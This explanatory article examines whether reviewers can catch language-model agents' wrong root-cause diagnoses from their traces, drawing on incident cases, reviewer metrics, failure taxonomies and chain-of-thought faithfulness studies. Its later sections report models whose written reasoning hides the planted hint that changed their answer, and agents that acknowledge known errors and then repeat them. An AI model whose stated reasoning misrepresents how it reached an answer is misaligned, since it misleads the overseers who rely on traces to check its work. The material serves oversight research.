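# Can human reviewers catch a language-model agent's wrong diagnosis from its reasoning trail?

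## What does a reviewer read, and what counts as catching an error?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting how a passage continues. A language-model agent runs such a model in a loop with tools. The model writes some reasoning, calls a tool such as a log search or a test script, reads the result, and repeats until it writes a conclusion. Engineers use these agents to find out why software fails, and physicians consult related systems about patients. Each run leaves a written record, called the trace, which a reviewer can read before deciding whether to act on the diagnosis. Whether the reviewer can tell a wrong diagnosis from a right one depends partly on what the trace contains and partly on what counts as catching an error.

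In software, this kind of diagnosis is called root-cause analysis (RCA), which means tracing a failure back to the component and fault that started it. Agents still get it wrong often enough to need checking. In *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* (2026), the model Qwen3.7-Plus picked a wrong root cause in 16.4% of cases, even with its most accurate set of structured tools. In *CTBench* (2026), a benchmark of faults in telecom networks, OpenAI's agent Codex running GPT-5.5 at a medium setting missed the exact answer on 66 of 126 tasks, under strict scoring that fails an answer if it leaves out one of two causes. At these rates, a reviewer might find that about a sixth or about half of an agent's diagnoses are wrong.

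### The loop

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes the loop that diagnosing agents still use. At step t, the model produces the next action from a context c_t, which holds every action and observation so far. Ordinarily that action comes from a set A of things the agent can do in its environment, such as running a search. *ReAct* enlarges the set to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. An action from L, called a "thought", changes nothing outside the model and returns no observation. It is added to the context, so that c_{t+1} = (c_t, thought), and can thereby influence what the model writes next.

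This matters to a reviewer because tool calls interact with systems outside the model and thoughts do not. Yao and colleagues expected that readers could separate information the model already had from information it had looked up, and could inspect the reasoning to understand why the model acted. The layout of the trace helps considerably with separating the two kinds of information. Understanding why the model acted also requires the stated reasons to be faithful, meaning that they reflect what actually led the model to its answer. A reason can seem plausible to a reader without being faithful.

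For root-cause analysis, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, count four things as part of the trace: the reasoning text, the tool calls with their justifications, the tool results, and any plan the agent drew up. The model had to justify every call because Riddell and colleagues added a compulsory "reasoning" field to each tool. Users of commercial models often see less. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appears to be a summary of the reasoning text instead of the text itself.

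### "Unable to open device mlx5_1"

*TSGuard* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a real wrong diagnosis from Microsoft's Azure cloud. One type of machine there has eight InfiniBand network cards, which carry the data traffic, and one ordinary Ethernet card for control messages. A job on one of these machines logged the warning "Unable to open device mlx5_1" from NCCL, NVIDIA's library for moving data between graphics processors. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, named hardware failure as the most likely cause and suggested confirming it with `ibv_devinfo`, a command that reports on InfiniBand devices.

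The hardware was fine. The user had misconfigured `NCCL_IB_HCA`, an environment variable (a setting that a program reads when it starts) that lists the cards NCCL should use for InfiniBand traffic. The user's setting included mlx5_1, which was the Ethernet card. The suggested check would not have helped, because users on these machines run their jobs in sealed environments called containers, where `ibv_devinfo` is unavailable even when everything works.

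GPT-4o's answer of "hardware" was plausible, since graphics-processor failures alone made up 52% of the roughly 1,300 incidents that Yang and colleagues analysed. But a user who believed it here would have reported a fault to the provider and waited, when they could have fixed the problem by changing a setting. The median incident in that year took 52.5 hours to mitigate.

GPT-4o only proposed the command, but suppose an agent had run it. In the trace below, the warning, the command and the conclusion come from the incident, and the rest is invented.

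| Part of the trace | Content | What a reviewer can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted evidence | The job logged "Unable to open device mlx5_1" | The job's log |
| Inference | The card has probably failed | Knowledge of the system, or a further test |
| Stated reason for a step | "I will run `ibv_devinfo` to confirm the fault" | Nothing outside the model |
| Tool call | `ibv_devinfo` | The machine's command history |
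| Tool result | An error; no device information | A rerun of the command |
| Inference | The error fits a dead card | Knowledge of the system, or the same command on a healthy machine |
| Conclusion | Hardware failure | What happens after someone replaces the card |

A reviewer who checks the quotations in this trace against their sources will find them all accurate, because the warning did appear and the command did fail. The mistake is in the two inferences. Checking quotations does catch other faults. Riddell and colleagues list agents that cite alerts absent from the data and agents that treat an imagined tool output as fact, and a text search exposes both. *Diviner* (2026), which describes an agent for diagnosing large infrastructure, gives the rule that a timeout or a refused request is not evidence that a symptom is absent. Such a failure is also not evidence that a fault is present.

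To notice the mistake, the reviewer would need to know the value of `NCCL_IB_HCA` and that mlx5_1 is the Ethernet card. NVIDIA's documentation page *Environment Variables* shows how easy it is to set the value incorrectly. NCCL treats each name in the list as a prefix unless an equals sign precedes it, so plain `mlx5` selects every card whose name begins that way, and `^=mlx5_1` excludes that card. At the logging level WARN, NCCL prints only error messages. At INFO, its default output also covers environment settings, so one rerun at that level could have put the value in the trace. Azure's on-call engineers knew that mlx5_1 was the Ethernet card, but a reviewer who didn't know could not have learned it from the trace.

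### Counting the errors a reviewer catches

Take a reviewer who accepts or rejects each of a pile of diagnoses. Two rates describe what that person does:

- detection rate = wrong answers rejected ÷ all wrong answers
- false-alarm rate = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers

Neither the detection rate nor the false-alarm rate means much alone, since a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect detection rate. The two measures come from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to measure separately how well people distinguish a signal from noise and how readily they report one. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply that theory to people who oversee AI systems.

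Whoever acts on the accepted diagnoses will care about a different number, which Palod and colleagues call false trust:

- false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

It is one minus what statisticians call precision. Unlike the other two rates, it depends on how good the agent is. If p is the share of diagnoses that are right, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

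false trust = (1 − p)(1 − d) ÷ [(1 − p)(1 − d) + p(1 − f)]

An invented example shows how much p matters. A reviewer rejects 10% of right diagnoses (f) and 50% of wrong ones (d). The reviewer sees 100 diagnoses from a middling agent and then 100 from a better one, with the same f and d both times.

| | 70 right, 30 wrong | 95 right, 5 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnoses accepted | 63 | 85.5 |
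| Wrong diagnoses accepted | 15 | 2.5 |
| All accepted | 78 | 88 |
| False trust | 15/78, about 19% | 2.5/88, about 3% |
| Detection rate | 50% | 50% |
| False trust if the reviewer accepts everything unread | 30% | 5% |

With the better agent, the false trust rate looks excellent, but half the errors still pass review. Most of the improvement comes from the agent, since accepting all 100 diagnoses unread would have given a rate of 5%. The reviewer also rejects 12 diagnoses, of which 9.5 were right. With about four in five objections mistaken, the reviewer has a reason to object less.

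The example's fixed 50% detection rate is probably too optimistic. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes the prevalence effect, known from research on visual search. When targets are rare, people more often say there are none, and they miss a larger share of those present. Reading a trace is a different task from spotting an abnormal blood cell, so the size of the effect may well differ. But if the effect carries over at all, reviewers will catch a smaller share of the agent's wrong diagnoses as the agent improves and errors become rarer.

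Experimenters usually avoid the problem by fixing p. Palod and colleagues showed each participant four right answers and four wrong ones, because even people who trust every answer do well with a near-perfect model. This is a sensible way to compare explanations, but a false-trust figure from such a study does not carry over to a workplace where the agent is right nine times in ten. Detection and false-alarm rates carry over better, though they are still subject to the prevalence effect.

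### What the reviewer would have said alone

All these rates leave out the reviewer's own opinion. An engineer who accepts a correct diagnosis may have judged it well, or may simply have thought the same beforehand. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore have people answer first, then see the advice, then answer again. They drop the cases where the first answer and the advice agree, and compute two ratios from the rest:

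- relative AI reliance = cases where the person switched to the correct advice ÷ cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right
- relative self-reliance = cases where the person kept the correct answer ÷ cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong

Both ratios should be close to 1. The second falls when an engineer suspects the `NCCL_IB_HCA` setting but drops that suspicion after reading the hardware diagnosis. Schemmer and colleagues use "over-reliance" only for that case. Many other researchers use it for any acceptance of a wrong answer, including by people who had no answer of their own. That wider sense is more useful when reviewers start without an opinion.

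Each ratio uses only some of the decisions a study collects. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) collected 736 decisions from 46 physicians who answered dermatology questions before and after seeing a model's answer. In 171 decisions, the physician was wrong at first and the model was right, and the physician switched in 110 of them (64.3%). In only 48, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer in 31 of them (64.6%). The second percentage is the one relevant to catching errors, and with only 48 decisions, its 95% confidence interval runs from 51% to 78%.

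Computing either ratio requires an answer that the reviewer recorded before seeing the agent's diagnosis. Outside an experiment, an engineer who opens a ticket with the diagnosis at the top has recorded no such answer. Researchers also haven't settled on these measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a 2026 review of how researchers measure reliance, compares them with other approaches and finds little research on whether any of them works across domains.

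Schemmer and colleagues also point out that judging an advisor's answers case by case helps only if the wrong ones differ from the right ones in some way a person could recognise. If the errors are random, the best policy is always to follow whichever is right more often, the person or the machine.

### Three jobs for a trace

An on-call engineer checking one answer needs the conclusion, the evidence for it and a way to test it, but not most of the trace. In the mlx5_1 case, someone who knows the machine can tell from one setting whether the diagnosis is right, without knowing why the model ran `ibv_devinfo`.

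To repair the agent, a developer has to find the step where it went wrong, a task called localisation. It is usually scored as the share of failed runs in which the reviewer names the right step. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) calls this the critical step and defines it as the earliest decisive error. An error is decisive if correcting it would have turned failure into success, assuming all earlier steps stayed the same and the rest of the run unfolded correctly. In the invented trace above, the critical step is the leap from "cannot open" to "has failed".

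To find the critical step, a reviewer needs the complete record in order, with the tool results word for word, because the evidence against a step may lie far from it. Qi and colleagues counted 381 errors in 50 failed runs, or 7.62 per run. The agents later repaired 61.9% of the non-critical errors, so the first mistake a reader spots may well be harmless. People can agree on the critical step, though less so on longer runs. Three annotators reached a Fleiss' kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.91 on customer-service runs averaging 29 steps and 0.67 on coding runs averaging 120. Labels in other collections are less reliable. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) found that annotators of the TRAIL benchmark sometimes assigned related errors to the tool's step and sometimes to the model's. Such inconsistencies limit how accurately the labels can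 measure a reviewer's ability to locate errors.

Models also often fail to name the step where a run went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced this as a task for automation, and its best method named the right step 14.2% of the time. Newer models do better on that paper's collection, but on the long coding runs, the best model that Qi and colleagues prompted directly reached only 17.4%, and their own system reached 24.4%. Stronger models have since replaced the ones they tested, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

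An auditor reviews runs afterward to judge whether the agent's process can be trusted, even when the answer was right. *Diviner* warns that "a lucky final answer can conceal an unreliable trajectory". In *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), an agent working on a cloud system correctly reported a selector mismatch, meaning that a service was looking for containers under labels they did not have, but the agent had never retrieved the labels. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) cites a benchmark, OpenRCA 2.0, on which agents named the right service 76.0% of the time but followed a verified path from fault to symptom only 61.5% of the time. An engineer who checks only the answer would pass every run that got it right, which is appropriate for that engineer's purpose.

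The auditor also depends on what the organisation kept in its review log, which the law sometimes requires. *Diviner* lists how evidence is lost: monitoring data expires, tools and permissions change, and reports written after an incident mix what people knew at the time with what they learned later. To judge the mlx5_1 diagnosis fairly a year later, an auditor would need a record of the setting that day, a note that `ibv_devinfo` never worked in those containers, and the other runs in which the agent took the same error as a sign of a broken card.

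## Do wrong diagnoses leave visible faults in the trace?

In the mlx5_1 case, the agent's quotations were all accurate, but its diagnosis was wrong. Researchers have since labelled the errors in several thousand traces from diagnosing agents, which gives some idea of how typical that case is. In the largest collection, the average trace contains about five kinds of reasoning error, and even traces that reach the right answer contain errors. Finding an error is therefore weak evidence that the diagnosis is wrong, although some kinds are much stronger evidence than others. Reviewers also can't find every error by looking for false statements, because one of the most common is failing to look at the relevant evidence.

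### How often agents get it wrong

Riddell and colleagues wanted to observe the model's reasoning separately from the rest of the agent, so they made the task easier than a real diagnosis. Statistical methods had already reduced the monitoring data to a list of alerts, and a map of the system showed which service called which and where each one ran. Each case had exactly one fault. The model returned three ranked hypotheses, each naming a component, a type of fault and the path by which it spread.

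GAIA, a public dataset, supplied 152 cases of injected faults in a system of 24 components. OpenRCA, a benchmark of failures in three kinds of web service, supplied 148 more from an online shop with 60 components. Six open models worked on these cases in up to three ways: the ReAct loop; a workflow called Plan-and-Execute, in which the model writes a plan and revises it as results come in; and a baseline with a single pass and no tools, in which the prompt contained all the alerts and the whole map. The 48,000 runs were repeated attempts at the same 300 cases.

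The table gives the percentage of runs in which the first hypothesis named both the right component and the right type of fault.

| Model (billions of parameters) | GAIA, single pass | GAIA, ReAct | GAIA, Plan-and-Execute | OpenRCA, single pass | OpenRCA, ReAct | OpenRCA, Plan-and-Execute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3) | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 3 (4) | 27 | 27 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 0 |
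| Qwen 3 (32) | 31 | 29 | 24 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.3 (70) | 25 | 27 | 23 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled (70) | 26 | no tool use | no tool use | 0.7 | no tool use | no tool use |
| Command R+ (104) | 21 | 19 | 14 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Random guessing | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Even when a correct answer in any of the three hypotheses counts, the best accuracy is 36% on GAIA and 8.8% on OpenRCA. Tools barely improved accuracy. The two smallest models did worse with planning, mostly because of execution errors, which ended 87.3% of the small Qwen model's runs and 77.3% of Llama 3.2's. A reviewer would at least notice these errors in the trace.

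Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, tested models on all 335 incidents in OpenRCA, which come from a telecom company, a bank and the online shop and include 68.5 gigabytes of raw monitoring data. An answer counted as fully right only if it gave the correct component, time and reason. Gemini 2.5 Pro was fully right in 12.5% of incidents, GPT-5 mini in 8.4%, GPT-OSS 120B in 6.9%, Solar Pro 2 in 5.7% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 3.9%.

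All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones score much higher, at least on other tests, where Qwen3.7-Plus was wrong about a sixth of the time and GPT-5.5 about half. Better models probably explain much of the improvement. Tools matter too. *Between Promise and Pain* (Cornacchia, Alabdulaal and colleagues, 2025) tested agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. On two performance problems, one agent's first choice was right in 30% of runs with raw monitoring data and 85% with tools that summarised it. On two configuration problems, another agent dropped from 100% to 80%. Both changes are imprecise estimates because each agent had only five repeats.

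### Sixteen kinds of bad reasoning

Riddell and colleagues drew up a list of 16 reasoning failures from 170 runs, revising it over seven rounds in which a person and a model labelled the same traces. The examples below are paraphrased from the instructions for the model that did the final labelling. The last column shows what a reader would need to catch each failure.

| Failure | Example | What would expose it |
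|---|---|---|
| Fabricated evidence | The agent cites a disk alert that does not exist | A search of the alerts |
| Simulated tool output | Unable to call a tool, the agent assumes a "connection refused" error and then cites it | A search of the tool results |
| Failure to update belief | The agent blames Redis, a data store; a tool shows Redis is healthy; the conclusion still blames it | The later tool result |
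| Internal contradiction | The agent reports no server errors, then several | The rest of the trace |
| Arithmetic error | A 20% rise becomes 200% | A calculator |
| Misread metric | The agent takes a falling memory reading as a sign of high memory use | The alert and the meaning of the metric |
| Temporal misordering | A save that began at 12:20 "causes" trouble that began at 12:15 | The timestamps |
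| Spurious causal link | The agent blames a machine's disk for delays in a service that does not run on it | The system map |
| Confused provenance | A web service logs an error from a service further down the chain, and the agent blames the web service | The wording of the log |
| Invalid inference | One failed request on one copy of a service means the whole service is down | Reports from the other copies |
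| Unjustified specificity | Every copy of a service raises alerts, and the agent blames one copy | The alerts for the others |
| Insufficient evidence | The alerts are real but fit several causes | Knowledge of the rival causes |
| Arbitrary selection | The agent investigates one login service when its twin raised the same alerts earlier | The full list of alerts |
| Anchoring | The agent plans to check three machines and checks one | The plan and the tool calls |
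| Excessive speculation | The agent theorises about the system map and never calls the tools that show it | The lack of tool calls |
| Repetition | Reply after reply opens with the same plan | A skim of the trace |

GPT-5 then labelled 3,073 traces. For each failure it reported, it had to quote the offending claim and the alert that the claim misdescribed, or state that no such alert existed. The researchers also gave it the true root cause, but told it not to mark a failure merely because the agent had reached a different one. Two of them checked 30 of the labelled traces and reported a Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance, of 0.92. That is high, but 30 traces are about 1% of the set, too few to establish much about the rarer failures. GPT-5's labels indicate what someone could find in a trace if they knew the true cause, which a reviewer on call does not.

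### What a reader could see

Sorting these errors by what it takes to notice them is more useful to a reviewer. The easiest to catch is a claim that contradicts a tool result in the same trace, such as blaming Redis when it was healthy. A reviewer needs little more than patience to catch this, provided the tool result is there to read.

In OpenRCA's standard agent, the fault behind a wrong diagnosis often isn't visible in the trace. One model, the Controller, does the reasoning and sends instructions to another, the Executor. The Executor writes code, runs it on the data and reports back in a few sentences. Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 answer yes-or-no questions about each of the 1,675 runs, and they verified its classifications themselves. In 71.2% of runs, the Controller had misinterpreted the returned data. Sometimes the Executor's code had answered a different question from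 the one the Controller asked, and the Controller accepted the summary anyway. A reader who saw only the summary would have no more information than the Controller had. When Kim and colleagues passed the code and its full output back to the Controller, communication errors fell by about 14 percentage points for GPT-5 mini and 15 for Claude Sonnet 4.

A false premise is harder to catch, because the evidence against it may lie outside the part that the agent quoted. Cornacchia and colleagues list "hallucinated reasoning paths" among the common failures of their agents. They give no rate, but their transcripts include examples. In one set of runs, nothing was wrong with the system. A database had started later than the service that depended on it, so the service's log filled with connection errors until the database came up, and the last line recorded a normal start. The agents took the old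 errors for a live fault. One eventually blamed a slow query and added an index to the database. Another ran out of steps while trying to patch the cluster's name-lookup service. An agent concluded that the system was healthy only once. To see the mistake, an engineer would need to read the log itself to the end, not just the agent's account of it.

In a leap, the premises are true but the conclusion does not follow from them. The database did have a slow query, but nothing linked it to the connection errors. To notice a leap, the reader has to think of another explanation that fits the same facts, and the trace may not suggest one.

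Kim and colleagues also found that agents mistook a symptom for the cause in 39.9% of runs. A trace from Cornacchia and colleagues shows that this mistake can look sound. The agent saw refused connections to a service, found that the service had no running copies, started one, confirmed that it was running and reported no remaining issue. Every observation was correct and the repair worked, but the deployment file still set the number of copies to zero, so the service would go down again at the next redeployment. To catch the mistake, a reader has to ask why there were no copies, which the agent never did.

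The last kind is evidence the agent never fetched. In 63.9% of Kim and colleagues' runs, the agent skipped a relevant component or measurement, for example by studying processor load and never querying the network. In 26.9%, it relied on only one of the three types of monitoring data. Such a trace may contain no wrong sentence, so the reader can notice the gap only by comparing the tool calls with a list of what the agent could have looked at. OpenRCA's prompt includes such a list, but in an ordinary incident the reader has to know what is missing, as with the value of `NCCL_IB_HCA`.

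Kim and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a template that required a hypothesis for every type of measurement, and tested it on 70 of the bank's incidents. The agent looked at more data but misread it about as often as before. Another prompt described the common errors and told the agent to avoid them. The agent acknowledged the descriptions in its reasoning and then made the same errors, so a reviewer who takes such an acknowledgement as a sign of care will be misled.

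One trace can fall into several of these categories, but the counts still allow a rough estimate of how many wrong answers a search for misread data would miss. About 125 of the 1,675 runs were fully right, and 482 had no labelled misreading. So at least 357 runs, about a fifth, gave a partly or wholly wrong answer with no labelled misreading.

### Which faults go with a wrong answer

Kim and colleagues counted errors over right and wrong runs together, so their figures can't show which errors matter. Riddell and colleagues made the comparison. For each failure they computed

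- risk difference = P(right answer | failure present) − P(right answer | failure absent)
- relative risk = P(right answer | failure present) ÷ P(right answer | failure absent)

Four failures stood out: anchoring, repetition, arbitrary selection of evidence and failure to update a belief. Each was associated with a risk difference below −0.15 and a relative risk below 0.55. For example, if agents were right in 40% of traces without one of these failures, they would be right in fewer than 22% of traces with it. The first three concern how the agent searched, and a reader who checks the trace one sentence at a time could easily miss them.

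Other failures did not consistently indicate a wrong diagnosis. Confused provenance and insufficient evidence occurred more often with right answers than with wrong ones. Riddell and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that the model give three hypotheses. A model that was confident in its first answer had to add weaker ones to fill the list. GPT-5 flagged these additions, but the trace still counted as right because one of the three hypotheses was. For simulated tool output and excessive speculation, the direction of the association depended on the workflow. In the ReAct loop, traces with these failures were at least about one and a half times as likely to be right. Under Plan-and-Execute they were less than a quarter as likely, largely because the failures there occurred in runs that had broken down.

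So the same visible fault can be a good sign in one agent and a bad sign in another. Some of the association may also come from the labelling, because GPT-5 knew the right answer. When it knew that an agent had missed the cause, it may have labelled as anchoring what it would otherwise have called focus.

Checking whether the agent's explanation fits the system, for instance whether the trouble could have travelled along the path it describes, is nearly useless for spotting a wrong diagnosis. With the ReAct loop on GAIA, the first hypothesis was right in 27% of runs for both Llama 3.3 and the small Qwen 3. Yet at least one of Llama's three paths existed on the system map in 73% of runs, compared with 2% for Qwen, which seldom used the tools that show the map. On OpenRCA, at least one of Llama's paths was again real in 73% of runs, but its three hypotheses included the right cause in only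 1.7%.

Failed tool calls look like a more promising sign, and a reader can spot them without knowing the system. Cornacchia and colleagues found that invalid calls, such as calls to tools that do not exist, made up 4.6% of all calls in successful runs and 23.2% in failed ones. But these percentages pool calls across runs, so a few runs in which an agent kept repeating the same bad call could account for much of the difference. The figures therefore don't measure how many failed runs a reader would catch this way.

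### Right answers from invalid traces

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses synthetic school mathematics because a program can check whether each step is valid, which nobody can do with certainty in an incident. Each problem defines some quantities in terms of others ("each Salt Marsh's Manatee equals 3 more than each Manatee's Ileum") and asks for one of them. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 counts. The program checks that the trace parses, that every symbol is defined, that the arithmetic is correct and that each step uses the right quantities.

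The researchers trained small models (124 million parameters) only on valid traces for problems of up to 15 operations, then tested them on longer problems, 4,096 at each length. Their counts show how well a reader would do by spotting every invalid trace and rejecting its answer.

| | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (wrong answers rejected) | 29 of 49 (59%) | 554 of 686 (81%) | 1,611 of 1,720 (94%) |
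| False-alarm rate (right answers rejected) | 20 of 4,047 (0.5%) | 256 of 3,410 (7.5%) | 750 of 2,376 (31.6%) |
| False trust (accepted answers that are wrong) | 20 of 4,047 (0.5%) | 132 of 3,286 (4.0%) | 109 of 1,735 (6.3%) |

On the hardest problems, then, a reader who never missed a flaw would catch nearly all the wrong answers but also reject almost a third of the right ones. Slightly over half of those rejected right answers (384 of 750) had traces that passed every check on form and arithmetic, so a reader who didn't go back to the problem would have found nothing wrong with them.

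Most of the faulty traces that reached the right answer did so by luck. One trace added 7 to the number of an owl's cells instead of the number of its organs, but both numbers were zero. Of the 377 traces on the hardest problems whose only fault was a step with the wrong inputs, 234 still reached the right answer because the mistaken quantity or the step's result happened to have the right value. In another 119, a later multiplication by zero removed the error. Such luck is common here because there are only 23 possible values and zero is the answer to about 15% of problems. It should be rarer in diagnosis, but a blind guess on GAIA still names the right component one time in ten.

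Most of the wrong answers with valid traces got past the program because it did not check how a step combined its inputs. For example, it passed a trace that multiplied the number of crocodiles by the number of bones in a lizard. This gap accounts for all 20 such cases at 15 operations and 124 of the 132 at 20. A stricter program would have caught them, because in a problem that states every fact needed, a sound derivation cannot end in a wrong answer. In a diagnosis, however, the agent may reason well from everything it fetched and still be wrong because of something it didn't fetch.

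Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on traces from other problems. One such model still correctly answered 82% of problems within the training range, mainly the short ones. Asked how many bones a shark has, it wrote three lines about canned peas and canned broth, then answered 11. Any human would reject that trace at a glance, even though the answer was correct.

The percentages will not carry over to people who review agents. Puduppully and colleagues warn against extrapolating directly from models this small. Their program also had a complete map of the dependencies and read every line, while an engineer has only a partial map and may skip lines when tired.

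### Signs in the shape of a trace

If checking each step is impractical, a reader might still sense that a trace is going badly. Sourav and Balwani (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Trace*, tested something similar by computer. They analyzed the order of the sentences in a trace, ignoring whether the sentences were true. The task was Boolean satisfiability, which means deciding whether any assignment of true and false to a formula's variables satisfies all of its clauses. A separate program supplied the correct answers. They used simple text patterns to tag each sentence by its function, such as planning, assigning a value, checking a clause or backtracking. From the tags, they computed how repetitive each trace was and how early it turned to the final answer.

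They first compared 105 pairs of traces in which Llama3-8B was wrong and Qwen3-14B was right on the same problem. The wrong traces were shorter (40 sentences against 60), and a larger share of their sentences checked clauses (61% against 49%). They also returned to recent patterns more often and began wrapping up earlier, 77% of the way through instead of 90%, but covered about as many of the clauses as the right traces did. This looks like hasty reasoning, but it could also be how Llama3-8B reasons even when it is right.

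Comparing each model's wrong traces with its own correct ones suggests that it is largely the latter. Most of the differences shrank in this comparison, and some reversed: OLMo2-13B did less checking when it was wrong than when it was right. The clearest difference across all three models was that wrong traces contained more backtracking. For Llama3-8B, that works out to roughly 1.6 backtracking sentences per wrong trace and 0.8 per correct one. A person can't detect a difference that small from one trace, though a program can detect it over a hundred.

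Sourav and Balwani also built a detector, calibrated it on each model's own correct traces, and ran it on new problems. It flagged 80.2% of Llama3-8B's wrong traces before the final answer, typically 23 sentences ahead, and 78.2% of OLMo2-13B's. For the larger Llama3-70B it flagged only 35.7%, with a median warning of zero sentences. They don't report false-alarm rates, which they say would be needed for deployment, and the detection figures mean little without them. A human reader also lacks the detector's calibration. An engineer who has read hundreds of traces from one agent might develop a feel for its bad runs, but the differences between models suggest that the engineer would have to develop it again whenever the agent changed.

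The most striking failures were on formulas that no assignment can satisfy, where Llama3-70B claimed to have found a satisfying assignment in 80% of its completed runs. The task required splitting the problem into cases and showing that each one fails, but the model kept testing candidate assignments. This resembles the agent that never fetches the decisive evidence, because in both cases a necessary step is missing. A score based on the structure of the full traces ranked a wrong trace above a right one about 80% of the time for this model. When the score used only the sentences before the final answer, that fell to 57%, compared with 50% by chance.

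A prompt that spelled out the missing procedure corrected 44 of 52 of these wrong answers, while a plain request to try again corrected 6. But the prompt also told the model that the formula might be unsatisfiable, and every formula in the test was unsatisfiable. Sourav and Balwani did not try the prompt on satisfiable formulas, so their results don't show how many right answers it would have made wrong.

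## Does the written reasoning show how the answer was reached?

A trace can be free of mistakes and still misrepresent how the model reached its answer. When researchers plant a hint that changes a model's answer, the reasoning text often doesn't mention the hint. In a 2026 test of 12 open models, the hint was missing about 30% of the time. These omissions matter a great deal to a developer repairing an agent, but less to an engineer who only has to decide whether a diagnosis is right, because the engineer can often check the argument without knowing how the model reached the diagnosis.

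### Plausible and faithful

Researchers had often confused how convincing an explanation is (plausibility) with how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning (faithfulness). Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separated the two in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They thought a plausible but unfaithful explanation might be the worst case, for example when a judge relies on it to understand why a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend.

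They also argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it. Anyone who understood the model would not need the explanation, and everyone else has nothing to compare it with. People who rate explanations are therefore rating how plausible the explanations seem.

Better decisions also don't prove that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that claims to highlight the words that mattered to a model, but actually highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because the highlights look more convincing when the model is right, yet the highlights don't show how the model works. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, accordingly treats usefulness as a third quality, separate from faithfulness.

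Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, break faithfulness into four conditions:

- Causal relevance: changing a step should change the answer. If the text could assert the opposite and the answer would stay the same, the step did no work.
- Causal dependence: the answer should come from the stated steps. Suppose a model is working out the perimeter of a triangle, and the prompt contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". If the model copies 32 from that line without mentioning it, the steps it wrote are not the reason for its answer.
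- Completeness: the text should disclose every factor that was critical to the answer, though not every internal calculation.
- Soundness: the steps should follow proper standards of reasoning. Barez and colleagues don't insist on this one, since a model that reasons badly can still report its reasoning accurately.

Any explanation simplifies, so a critic can nearly always find a case where it differs from what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore wanted researchers to measure how faithful explanations are for a given model and kind of question, instead of declaring a method faithful or not. Most tests since then have reported faithfulness as a rate for particular models and kinds of question.

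### Planting a hint

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) introduced the best-known test of whether written reasoning shows how a model reached its answer. As Barez and colleagues describe it, Turpin's team reordered the multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their written reasoning contained detailed arguments for the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

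In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic later applied the idea to reasoning models, which developers train to write at length before answering. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

The newest rates for a wide range of models come from Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, who tested 12 models with publicly available weights on 498 multiple-choice questions. The procedure has four steps:

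1. Ask the model a question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Pick a wrong option at random and ask again with a hint that points to it.
3. Keep the run only if the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Have another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether the reasoning text openly relies on the hint.

The faithfulness rate is then

faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all switched answers

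Five kinds of written hint led to 10,276 switched answers, and the reasoning text acknowledged the hint for 7,161 of them (69.7%). The table also gives rates from a second method, which searched for telltale phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three models.

| Model | Acknowledged, Claude Sonnet 4 as judge (%) | Acknowledged, phrase search and panel (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
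| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9 | 97.6 | +7.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9 | 94.7 | +9.8 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0 | 71.9 | −9.1 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3 | 96.0 | +20.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8 | 94.8 | +20.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1 | 91.2 | +18.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3 | 98.9 | +30.6 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 62.8 | 75.1 | +12.3 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 60.9 | 67.4 | +6.5 |
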